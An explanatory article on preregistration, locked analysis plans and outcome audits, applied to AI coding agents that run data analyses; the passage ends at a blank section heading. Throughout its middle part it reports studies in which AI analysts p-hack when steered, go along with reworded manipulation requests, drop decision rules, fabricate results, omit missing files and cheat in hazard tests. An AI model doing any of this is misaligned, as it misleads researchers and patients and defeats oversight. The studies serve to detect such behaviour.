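# Preregistration, locked analysis plans and outcome audits as checks on AI data analysis

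## What preregistration, locked plans and outcome audits are

Preregistration, locked analysis plans and outcome audits are checks against researchers choosing their result after seeing the data. To preregister a study, researchers file a dated, public record of what they will measure and how they will analyse the data, before they have seen any of it. A locked analysis plan sets out the statistics in detail, and nobody can change it without leaving a trace once researchers can see the data. An outcome audit compares the finished report with the registration, outcome by outcome.

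The checks come from clinical trials, experiments in which patients receive one treatment or another, usually at random. Years of a company's investment may depend on a single comparison in a trial. Economists and psychologists later adopted the checks, which now also apply to AI analysts, AI systems that plan, code, run and report a data analysis with little or no human direction. An AI analyst faces the same choices as a human statistician and can work through far more of them in an afternoon.

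### The vocabulary of a trial

Before anyone can say whether a heart failure drug worked better than placebo in a trial, somebody has to decide what counts as working. The primary outcome is the measurement on which the study's main conclusion will rest (regulators also call it the primary endpoint or primary variable). Secondary outcomes support it or bear on some further benefit. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance to drug companies, describes such a trial with hospital admission for heart failure as the primary outcome and survival as a secondary one. A drug that succeeds on a secondary outcome but fails on the primary one generally does not win approval, as Olken (2015) explains to fellow economists in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*.

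When the trial ends, its statisticians compare the two groups and calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one they observed if the drug has no effect. Suppose 24% of the placebo group and 18% of the drug group went into hospital, and p is 0.03. If the drug had no effect, about 3 trials in 100 would show a gap at least that wide, in either direction. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, so a drug with no effect will pass the test about 1 time in 20. Each such pass is called a false positive, or Type I error.

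"The effect of the drug" can mean more than one thing. The PIONEER 1 trial compared semaglutide with placebo in people with type 2 diabetes. Patients whose blood sugar stayed too high could take rescue medication, and the investigators expected more of the placebo group to need it. An analysis could estimate how the groups compare regardless of extra medication, or how they would compare if nobody had taken any. Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues (2023), in *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials*, use the case to argue that there is no single true effect until someone has chosen the question. The estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis aims to estimate. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) distinguishes it from the estimator, which is the method, and the estimate, which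 is the resulting number. An analyst who has seen the results for both questions can choose the question with the more favourable result.

The analysis plan (in trials, the statistical analysis plan) is a document that specifies which patients to include, how to define each outcome, which model to fit and how to handle missing data. For a trial like PIONEER 1, it would state whether the comparison includes blood sugar readings taken after rescue medication. A registry is a public database of studies. The sponsor of the heart failure trial might enter "hospital admission within 12 months" as its primary outcome on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, before the first patient joins.

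Three problems can distort the results that reach readers. Publication bias affects whole studies. For example, if two trials of a drug find no effect and a third finds a benefit, only the third may be published. P-hacking happens within one study. An analyst might run the comparison with and without the patients who stopped taking their tablets, and with and without adjusting for age, then report whichever version gave a p-value below 0.05. Outcome switching is an undeclared mismatch between the outcomes a team registered and those it published. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, lists its forms: omitting a registered primary outcome, introducing a new one, demoting a primary outcome to secondary, promoting a secondary outcome to primary, or changing the time of measurement.

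*COMPare* (2019), an Oxford project by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, checked trials in five leading medical journals against their registered outcomes. One team publishing in *The Lancet* had split length of hospital stay into two outcomes, stay among survivors and days to death. The team had a good reason, since a treatment that kills people early also shortens their stay, but they did not mention the change in the paper.

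### What choosing afterwards does to the error rate

Suppose a drug has no effect on anything. Each outcome tested still has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, which is a false positive. If *k* outcomes are independent, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^*k*, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^*k*.

| Independent outcomes (*k*) | At least one "significant" difference, either direction (1 − 0.95^*k*) | At least one in the drug's favour (1 − 0.975^*k*) |
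|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |

The last column is included because readers will come across both sets of figures. A conventional test splits its 5% error rate evenly between false findings of benefit and false findings of harm. In 2022 the FDA counted only the errors that would help a drug to market, which gives about a 22% chance of at least one such error across ten outcomes. An FDA passage quoted by RAPS, a body for regulatory-affairs professionals, counts errors in both directions and gives about 10% for two outcomes. Counting both directions suits an analyst who would welcome any difference, while counting one suits an analyst who wants a particular answer.

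Olken imagines a "nefarious researcher" with 100 variables and an experiment that had no effect. On average, five variables will differ significantly between the groups, half of them in the direction the researcher wants. If the variables are independent, the chance of at least one significant difference in that direction is about 92%.

Real outcomes are rarely independent, which lowers these error rates. Hospital admissions and days spent in hospital rise and fall together, so a chance result in one usually appears in the other, and testing both adds little to the risk of a false positive. If two outcomes were perfectly correlated, the error rate would stay at 5%.

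Other choices raise the rate again. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices that yields one estimate. Five outcomes, three sets of control variables and two ways of handling missing data make 30 specifications, and the option of analyzing everyone, only men or only women makes 90. Putting 90 into the formula would give 99%, which is too high because most of those analyses reuse the same patients and give similar results. But the true rate cannot be lower than the rate for the five outcomes alone, and it will normally be higher. Subgroups raise it especially, because the groups of men and women have no patients in common. Testing each group separately gives a useless drug two independent chances to appear effective, even on a single outcome, and raises the error rate from 5% to about 10%.

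This can happen even if nobody runs all 90 or means any harm. Olken gives the example of a person whose height is recorded as 20 metres. Someone must decide what to do about that record and many less obvious ones, and will often know which way each decision moves the result.

Multiple testing is easy to correct for when the number of tests, *k*, is known. The Bonferroni adjustment divides the significance threshold by *k*, so each of 20 outcomes must reach 0.0025, and the overall error rate drops back to just under 5%. But when a report gives only one p-value, readers cannot tell that the analyst looked at nineteen others and left them out. The three checks work largely by disclosing *k* or reducing it to one.

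### Confirmatory and exploratory analysis

A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that the researchers stated in advance, whereas in an exploratory analysis the data may suggest the hypothesis. The FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) is the US edition of a guideline written for Europe, Japan and the United States. It lets an analysis count as confirmatory only if the analysis was envisaged in the protocol (the document that governs the trial) or in a formal amendment to it.

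How much a finding should be trusted depends partly on whether the researchers chose the outcome before seeing the results, even though the data are the same either way. Olken gives the example of an after-school tutoring programme. The researchers name test scores as their primary outcome and find no effect on them, but school dropout falls significantly. By the logic of prespecification, policymakers should rely on the dropout finding much less than if the researchers had named dropout beforehand. By the arithmetic above, a programme with no effect would appear to work 5% of the time if the researchers had committed to dropout, but 23% of the time if they would have reported a success on any of five independent outcomes. The formula for the paper's p-value assumes that they committed to one outcome, even if they did not.

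None of this counts against exploration, which Waldron and Allen (2022), in *Not all pre-registrations are equal*, call vital for discovery. Under E9, most confirmatory trials are expected to include some, provided that the report keeps it strictly separate from the planned work. The FDA does not ask for multiple-testing corrections on exploratory outcomes, because nobody is supposed to base a conclusion on them. The harm comes from presenting exploratory work as confirmatory. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* describes researchers who fit a hypothesis to an interesting finding and then write as if the hypothesis had come first, which hindsight can lead people to do without noticing. *Preregistration of exploratory research* states that the same data cannot both generate a hypothesis and test it.

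Ideally, researchers would explore first and confirm later in fresh data, but Olken doubts that this usually happens outside medicine. The US National Science Foundation's whole budget for social and economic sciences was about $100 million in 2013, compared with billions a year for drug trials, so most follow-up experiments never take place and the exploratory finding is all that anyone will have. Readers must then decide how heavily to discount it, and there is no agreed answer. Cheap AI analysis does little to help, because new data are scarce.

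### What each check does and what it leaves undone

Registration is a sponsor's public commitment to a trial and its outcomes. Anyone can see that the trial exists and which outcome the sponsor put first, so the sponsor can no longer withhold an unwelcome result without leaving a visible gap. US law and the major medical journals now require registration for clinical trials. But *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the manual to the standard checklist for trial reports, warns that registry entries often leave "large ambiguity" about the analysis. By the standard of the FDA's E9, even "mortality" is too vague a primary outcome. It could mean the share of patients alive on a fixed date or a comparison of survival times over the whole trial, and the two can give different p-values.

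The locked plan removes that remaining freedom. In a blinded trial, nobody who runs the study knows which patients received the drug. E9 requires the statisticians to finish the plan before anyone breaks the blind, and it requires a formal record of when each event took place. Until the blind is broken, they may inspect the data with the treatment groups hidden and revise the plan based on what they find. Once the treatment assignments are known and the analyses have begun, the plan should not change. A locked plan can still leave most of the choices open if it is vague. Olken's rule of thumb is to imagine giving the plan to two programmers, who should both be able to construct the outcome variable without asking a question and should get the same answer.

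A locked plan also does not replace a clear registration, as the dispute over the PATHWAY-2 trial showed. When Goldacre and colleagues challenged the trial's outcomes, the investigators replied that they had followed a detailed plan published before unblinding. But the trial's registry entries for February and July 2015 listed different outcomes, and neither list matched the protocol of June 2015. If the investigators chose their outcomes before unblinding, as they said, the results cannot have influenced the choice, which makes this a milder fault than switching outcomes after seeing the results. Even so, readers could not tell which of the three lists the investigators had committed to.

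Registrations and plans don't force researchers to report faithfully, so audits check whether they did. In one comparison of 102 trials with their protocols, which Hopewell and colleagues cite, 62% of reports had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome. In another, of 48 Canadian-funded trials, the figure was 40%. None of the 150 reports mentioned a change. Both rates are above the median of 31% found in a systematic review of 27 such studies, which Goldacre and colleagues summarise. The middle half of those studies had rates between 17% and 45%.

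A deviation is any difference between the registered plan and what the researchers did or reported, and it need not be a fault. Hopewell and colleagues reproduce a model example from a trial whose primary outcome was all-cause mortality. The trial's monitoring board, looking at masked data, saw that too few patients were dying for a trial of the planned size to be conclusive. The steering committee added a second primary outcome, death or admission to hospital for heart disease, and the published report gave the change and the reason. An auditor would record this as a declared deviation and take no further action.

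Audits also leave two gaps. First, finding a discrepancy does not correct it. Goldacre and colleagues sent five journals 58 letters, one for each misreported trial. The journals published 23 of them, and two journals rejected every letter. Only eight teams of researchers clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy in public. Second, these audits only compare documents. If an analyst tried forty specifications that a loose plan allowed and reported the best, the report would still match the registration and the auditor would find nothing. Catching this requires a record of the analysis itself, which for an AI analyst is the run log, the complete set of its prompts, code, outputs and decisions.

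### AI analysts and who uses them

The tools in ordinary use that come closest to an AI analyst are coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex. Given a dataset and a question, an agent writes the analysis code, runs it, reads the results and revises its approach without waiting for a person. The best count of researchers who use them is *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. In February and March 2026, 81% had tried AI chatbots in their research, but only 20% used coding agents more than once a week, the survey's threshold for adoption. Adoption was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% among public health researchers. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs had adopted agents, more than twice the share of tenured professors. Among agent users, 97% had AI write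 code for analysing quantitative data.

The 20% figure has several limits. Anthropic recruited respondents for a study that offered access to paid Claude accounts, which probably attracted people already curious about AI and so raised the figure. The question covered only agents that run in a programmer's command line, which lowered the figure by missing anyone who used an agent through a desktop app. Adoption may well have changed since March. The figure also includes researchers who read and correct every line an agent writes, and who therefore have not handed the analysis over to it. The respondents were social scientists, so the figure does not carry over to statisticians in drug companies.

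Agent users also reported posting about 75% more working papers over six months than colleagues in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but there was no sign that they submitted more papers to journals. They may have been more productive before they used agents. If the agents did cause the gap, the extra analyses are appearing first in papers that no journal editor or referee has checked. The survey did not cover how an agent chooses an analysis when its instructions leave the choice open, and experimenters have had to test that directly.

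## How AI systems behave when an analysis is left open

An analyst who asks whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state has to choose the countries and survey years, decide which answers count as support, and decide what to adjust for. Experimenters have given AI analysts open questions like this thousands of times and compared the reports. They can keep the data and the question fixed, change a few sentences of the instructions, and run the same analyst again, which was never practical with human statisticians.

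### The same data, different answers

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 runs on three datasets: football referees' red cards, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. Each AI analyst received one hypothesis, such as that referees send off dark-skinned players more often than light-skinned ones. The researchers fixed the estimand so that analysts could not disagree merely because they had measured different things. The analysts decided how to clean the data, which control variables to include and which statistical model to use. They ran on four language models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3), without human intervention.

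The hypothesis tested on the election surveys concerned television news and how well people's political labels match their policy views. Valid runs produced both positive and negative estimates. The spread came from ordinary choices, such as how many control variables to include, how to calculate standard errors and whether to pool election years.

Human teams disagree in much the same way. When 29 of them analysed the red-card data for a study published in 2018, 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, compared AI agents with human teams directly on the immigration question, which 73 human teams had already answered from the same data. They ran Claude Code (on Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (on GPT-5.5) 20 times each. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run and Codex about 18, compared with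 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams. In all three groups, most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The agents did not settle on one standard method, and *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports the same result for 150 AI agents.

An AI analyst given an open question returns one answer at random from a range of defensible ones. This is harmless if the user runs it once and reports the result. But under neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded in 2 of its 20 runs that immigration reduces support for welfare. At that rate, someone who ran it ten times and kept the most favourable report would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one that supported the hypothesis, without giving the agent any improper instructions.

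### Steering the analyst

Bertran and colleagues also varied the persona they asked the AI to adopt. One persona was neutral, one thought the hypothesis implausible and one thought it true. The researchers told the other two, the "confirmation-seeking" personas, to search for specifications that favoured the hypothesis while staying within conventional practice, and pressed one much harder than the other. Support for the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking personas on the election surveys, and by 66 points on the programming trial.

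An AI auditor then read the full transcript of every run, including code and intermediate output, and scored each run on 13 aspects of method. The auditor passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. The table shows the share it rejected.

| Persona | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 Coder 480B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 8% | 21% | 13% | 31% | 21% |
| Neutral | 5% | 29% | 19% | 29% | 23% |
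| Believing | 3% | 21% | 17% | 31% | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | 41% | 39% | 33% | 82% | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | 48% | 32% | 57% | 84% | 57% |

Some rejected runs contained invented results, the wrong estimand or no measure of uncertainty. These faults appeared under every persona, which is why about a fifth of the neutral runs failed too. The auditor also flagged a lot of specification search and overclaiming under the confirmation-seeking personas. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it.

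Steering remained after the audit because much of it went through choices that are individually acceptable. Suppose there are two reasonable ways to calculate a standard error and the AI takes the one that gives the smaller p-value. A reviewer who asks whether the method suits the data will pass either. The scoring instructions that Bertran and colleagues print cover the estimand, the study design, diagnostics, robustness and whether the conclusion follows, but not how many specifications the analyst tried or why it kept the one it reported. The auditor often noticed a search anyway, since it had the transcript, but it had no plan to compare the result with, so it could only judge whether the analysis was reasonable.

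The size of the effect should be interpreted with care. The confirmation-seeking instructions were long, presented the task as a stress test and asked for an exhaustive search, so a user would have to write them deliberately. The believing and sceptical personas are closer to what an enthusiastic researcher might type without thinking, and the difference between them was modest.

Whether an agent agrees to manipulate an analysis depends on how the user words the request. Samuel Asher and colleagues, in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), ran 640 sessions on data from four published studies that had found no effect. The agents refused when the researchers openly asked them to manipulate the analysis to get a significant result, but complied when the researchers described much the same search through possible analyses as a way of reporting uncertainty. Refusals are therefore weak protection,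 because a user can avoid them by describing the task differently. Estimates from randomised experiments were distorted less than those from observational studies, because a randomised experiment leaves few choices that can change the result, while in an observational study the analyst must decide what to adjust for.

### Does a stated belief matter?

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that telling an AI analyst what you believe can influence its analysis even if you don't tell it to look for supporting results, although other evidence so far suggests that a stated belief has little effect without that instruction. They gave Claude Code (on Claude Sonnet 4.6) one of two opposing beliefs on each of four questions: immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenage mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Every agent was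 told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to p-hack. Twenty agents per belief per question produced 160 reports.

The agents' reports followed their beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration agents was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with the same opposing views. Shuffling the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare reduced the gap between agents but did not eliminate it, so their analytic choices produced at least part of it.

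Alizadeh and colleagues ran a similar test on the same immigration question and found no such effect. They told the agents that they themselves believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The average estimate barely changed for either agent. Verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 of 20 runs for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, increases small enough that they could be due to chance.

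The two experiments used different AI models, but the difference in procedure seems more likely to explain their different results. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit ten statistical models, look at the results, and repeat this for ten rounds before choosing one of the hundred models to report. Agents with opposite beliefs had nearly identical results after the first round, but the gap grew with each round and widened again when they chose which model to report. Alizadeh and colleagues let the agents organise their own work and averaged over every model an agent ran. That average would barely reflect a biased choice from a balanced set of models. If this explanation is right, beliefs bias an analysis mainly when the agent looks at the results repeatedly, and an AI analyst that cannot see the outcome data while choosing its model has far less opportunity to act on its beliefs.

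Readers would not have noticed a problem in most of the finished reports. Miao and colleagues gave an AI reviewer summaries about as detailed as the methods section of a published paper, and it found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 (86%). Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics checked a sample of 40, and a majority of reviewers passed 31 of them. The human reviewers did not agree with one another very well, so passing review is a loose standard for a sound analysis. But the AI reviewer passed analyses on the two sides of each question at similar rates.

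### Choosing the analysis and stating the conclusion

A regression gives an estimate, but reaching a verdict on whether the hypothesis is supported also requires a rule. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, for example, one plan's rule was that the hypothesis would be supported if at least four of six coefficients were negative and significant. Another part of the experiment showed that the estimate and the verdict can be wrong independently of each other.

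This time the researchers told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, within the margin of error. But the number of its verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20, while Codex's rose only from 3 to 5.

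Under the confirmatory instruction, Claude Code mostly reached a verdict of support by leaving the decision rule out of its plan. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 written plans had a section setting out when it would declare support, and 10 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. Under the confirmatory instruction, those numbers fell to 8 and 2. Of the 12 plans with no criterion, at least 10 ended in a verdict of support. The agent bent a rule outright in only three cases. In one of them, it wrote that the conclusion depended on which summary it used, then based its verdict on a count of favourable coefficients instead of the non-significant test that its plan had made primary.

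The instruction did ask for supportive results, so some of the shift is simply the agent following it. The finding also rests on one agent and one question. Even so, an auditor who compared only the coefficients from the two sets of runs would conclude that the instruction had no effect, and one who read only the conclusions would think the evidence had reversed. A plan that specifies the model but not how to reach a verdict from the numbers leaves the interpretation open.

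People have this weakness too. Among the 73 human teams, the share of favourable test results explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes the "intelligence" an analyst needs to choose good methods from the "integrity" needed to reach the same conclusion when irrelevant cues change. Claude Code's regressions were about as good under pressure as without it, so a test of its statistical skill would not have revealed the fault.

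### An ordinary request for a finding

Most users fall somewhere between neutral experimenters and determined p-hackers. They have a dataset and hope to find something in it. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested that situation on newer models by simulating 100 randomised trials of an employment programme that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress, measured at 6 and 12 months. The researchers asked the agent for one compelling, defensible finding to motivate a team's next study. They also encouraged it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

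When there is no true effect, an analyst who committed to one test in advance would report p ≤ 0.05 in about 5% of trials. GPT-6-Luna did so in 97 of 99 usable trials (98%). On simulated data with no true effects, GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time, the lowest rate of four agents.

If the 18 outcomes (nine at two dates) were independent, an analyst who always reported the best one would find significance in 1 − 0.95^18, or 60%, of trials. Correlation between the outcomes would lower that figure. GPT-6-Luna reached 98%, so it must also have searched through the choices of sample and regression model, which the researchers had left open too.

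Simulated data can differ from real data, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test on data from three published economics experiments. They shuffled who had received the treatment in two of them and added an imaginary treatment to the third. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets.

The error came entirely from the agent's choice of which test to report, not from its code. When the researchers ran the agent's finished programs from related simulations on new data that contained no effect, the programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as valid tests should. To measure how the agent chose, the researchers restarted it on random subsets of the data. It picked its original analysis on about 10% of the subsets where that analysis gave a p-value at least as small as the reported one, and on 0.3% of the others.

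The agents' own precautions did not stop the results from influencing which analysis they chose. In a reanalysis of data on immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Agents also corrected their p-values for multiple testing, but they chose which tests to count after looking at the data. Behaviour varied between models. On a well-known minimum wage dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same specification throughout, while GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the data favoured it.

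The researchers had asked for exploration, so it would be unfair to call all of this p-hacking. They also left the preregistrations of the three real studies out of the agents' materials, because a plan would have obstructed the behaviour they wanted to measure. But the p-values carried almost no information about whether the simulated programme worked. The agent reported p < 0.05 in 98% of trials when the programme had no effect, and in 100% when the researchers made it raise employment by 6.2 percentage points.

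### Results that were never there

Besides choosing among real results, an AI analyst may report an analysis it did not carry out. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues saw confident reports whose results were entirely made up. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a similar failure that a user could cause unintentionally. The researchers asked two coding agents to rerun published analyses, some of which could not be completed with the files supplied. Under ordinary instructions, both agents correctly said so. When the researchers worded the task as confirming the published findings, both stopped reporting the problem and filled the gaps with numbers from the published paper, producing plausible but wrong output.

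The newest models still leave obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. In data analysis, the missing file might contain a hospital's records, and a report that doesn't mention its absence would describe a different set of patients from the one in the plan.

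Rates of outright cheating differ widely between models. The security company Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The scenarios were not statistical analyses, so these percentages do not carry over to a clinical dataset. Still, the gap between Google's two Gemini models makes it unsafe to assume that one model's good record applies to another, even from the same company.

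Selection has also appeared in systems that automate entire machine-learning projects, from idea to written paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems of this type for four failings, including choosing which experiment to report after seeing the test scores. They found several of the four and warn that users can easily overlook them. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, similarly warn that agents answering statistical questions can reach falsely optimistic conclusions in ways that users find hard to detect.

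### Why a few robustness checks no longer reassure

Economists customarily guard against a lucky specification by repeating the analysis with other control variables, another sample or another model, and printing the results in a table of robustness checks. Readers trust the finding more if it survives. This practice depends on the checks being laborious, because an author who can run hundreds of them can print only the few that support the finding.

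Sekeres models this in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*. A journal accepts a paper if the author submits *k* favourable tests. Each test comes out favourable with probability α if the hypothesis is false and with a higher probability β if it is true. The author runs *n* tests and submits only the favourable ones. The editor should therefore consider how likely the author was to find *k* favourable results in *n* tests, rather than in *k* tests.

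Take *k* = 5, α = 5% and β = 50%, and suppose that one hypothesis in ten is true. The model then gives these figures:

| Tests the author ran | Chance that a false hypothesis yields five favourable tests | Chance that the hypothesis is true, given five favourable tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 1 in 3 million | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 98% |
| 100 | 56% | 16% |
| 200 | 97% | 10% |

The printed table of five checks looks the same in every row. By the last row, it gives the editor no evidence about the hypothesis, and the chance that the hypothesis is true is back to one in ten.

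*Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, by dyb, summarises a 2026 working paper by Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres. Their automated pipeline, built on Claude Code, reproduced a paper's baseline analysis in 14 minutes. The fastest human team in a large replication project had needed 40 hours for a reanalysis, so they estimate that testing has become about 172 times faster. By their calculation, a journal would have to raise the number of favourable checks it demands from 50 per paper, the median number of regressions that authors reported, to about 7,000 to keep false findings at 5% of what it accepts.

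Fishman and Sekeres use the figure of 7,000 checks to show that counting favourable checks is no longer a sensible way to screen papers, not to recommend that anyone ask for that many. The figure rests on a single timing with one company's models and on 103 papers from one association's economics journals. Using the fastest human team for comparison probably understates the time saved, since the average reanalysis in the project took 13 days. Requiring a stricter p-value does not make counting checks reliable again, because the researcher in Fishman and Sekeres's model responds by searching for longer.

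The simple model's weakest assumption is that the tests are independent. Checks on the same data tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 specifications amount to fewer than 200 separate attempts, and the table above exaggerates how quickly the evidence weakens, as Sekeres acknowledges. His assumption of a fixed list of reasonable tests errs in the opposite direction, because, as *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) points out, an AI agent searches over anything it can write as code. If a researcher can also try many hypotheses and submit the one that looks best, even a complete set of tests on that hypothesis will not expose the search.

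AI also makes it easier for sceptics to test a published result. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) notes that it is now trivial to turn a published paper into a multiverse analysis, which runs all the reasonable specifications and shows the full range of results. This requires access to the data, which readers of a drug trial rarely have.

### How AI analysts differ from human ones

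Human analysts usually have a stake in the result, such as a publication, a promotion or a product. An AI analyst has no career, and Alizadeh and colleagues caution against reading intent into what their agents did. But a sentence in the instructions can still bias its analysis towards the result its user wants, and in the case of the simulated employment programme, a request for a compelling finding was enough. Conflict-of-interest rules require researchers to declare who pays them. The equivalent disclosure for an AI analyst is the exact text of its instructions, which Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish with the code and data.

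The speed of AI analysis changes the scale of the problem more than its nature. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, an analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A statistician trying a hundred specifications by hand would need time and probably colleagues, some of whom might object. Using AI models to label data is also cheap, and *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that a researcher can rerun and revise the labelling at will.

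An AI analyst may also have seen the published answer in its training data. In Bertran's pilot runs, some analysts recited the known findings on red cards instead of analysing the file they were given. So when a public dataset is well known, nobody can be confident that an AI analyst wrote its plan before seeing the results. To guard against this, Gunsilius and colleagues removed names, renamed variables and changed dates, then searched the logs of 24,542 sessions for any mention of the original studies and found none. The search rules out open recognition of a study, but an agent could still have leaned towards a familiar answer without naming its source. New trial data avoid this problem because no model can have seen them.

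People also respond to pressure, but the effect of instructions on AI analysts is less predictable from one model to the next. Given the same confirmatory instruction, Claude Code dropped a common type of regression model that Codex took up, and across 193 coded decisions the two agents' changes were essentially unrelated. Findings about one model may not hold for its successor. Runs of a single model can also resemble one another more than human teams do. Two Codex specifications typically shared 70% of their coded choices, compared with about 45% for two human specifications. Agreement among twenty Codex runs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among twenty human teams, because the runs may all have made the same mistake.

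AI analysts are easier to check than human ones in one respect, because researchers can restart an AI analyst from a clean copy of its files, with the same instructions and different data, as many times as their budget allows. This lets them test whether a different p-value would have changed the analyst's decision. A human statistician cannot forget results they have already seen, so researchers cannot rerun their decision in the same way.

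## What registration changed in clinical trials and other sciences

Clinical trials have the longest record of what happens when researchers must publicly declare their outcomes. That record is clearest for antidepressants, because the FDA holds the results of trials that companies never published.

### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in the journals

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its Phase II and Phase III trials, the mid-sized and large ones that test whether the drug works. FDA reviewers therefore see the failures as well as the successes. In 2008 a team led by the psychiatrist Erick Turner compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that the FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive and that companies published all but one of those.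 *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that 23 of the 74 trials stayed unpublished, so 22 of the 36 trials with negative or doubtful results never reached a journal.

Some of the negative trials that were published appeared in a form that obscured the negative result. An article might open its results with a comparison that favoured the drug, although the trial had failed on the primary outcome on file with the FDA. Only 4 of the 36 negative trials (11%) appeared in a form that agreed with the FDA's verdict.

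*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* adds 31 newer trials to the 74 and tracks how all 105 were published. The FDA had judged 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials and 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 were reported as positive because their authors left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped primary and secondary ones, which nobody could have discovered from the articles alone. Another five had abstracts that recommended the drug despite the negative results. A doctor who read the journals would therefore have found 67 of 77 trials (87%) in favour of antidepressants, although the FDA had judged only about half of the 105 positive.

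The difference in apparent strength varied widely between drugs. The effect of fluoxetine (Prozac) was 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the published data, and the effect of nefazodone was 41% smaller.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four drugs the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. They measured each effect as the difference in depression scores between drug and placebo, divided by the typical spread of patients' scores.

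| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Median number of patients per trial | 148 | 440 |
| Negative trials reported in line with the FDA's verdict | 11% | 47% |
| Amount by which journals overstated the effect | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Reporting improved, but more than half of the negative trials of newer drugs still went unpublished or appeared in a misleading form. The newer drugs' effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, so a reader of the journals would have overestimated it by about a fifth.

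Public registries grew up between the two groups of trials and may have led to more negative trials being published. The list of trials that Turner and colleagues print offers some support for this. Eight of the 15 negative trials of newer drugs have a registry number, and all eight reached a journal. The five trials marked as unpublished have none. However, all five tested the same drug, vilazodone, so its developers' practices could explain the pattern just as well. The newer trials were also three times the size of the older ones, and a trial with 440 patients is harder to leave unpublished. Registration also did not guarantee accurate reporting. Two of the eight registered trials, both of desvenlafaxine, were published with significant p-values where the FDA had found no significant effect.

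### What the reforms required

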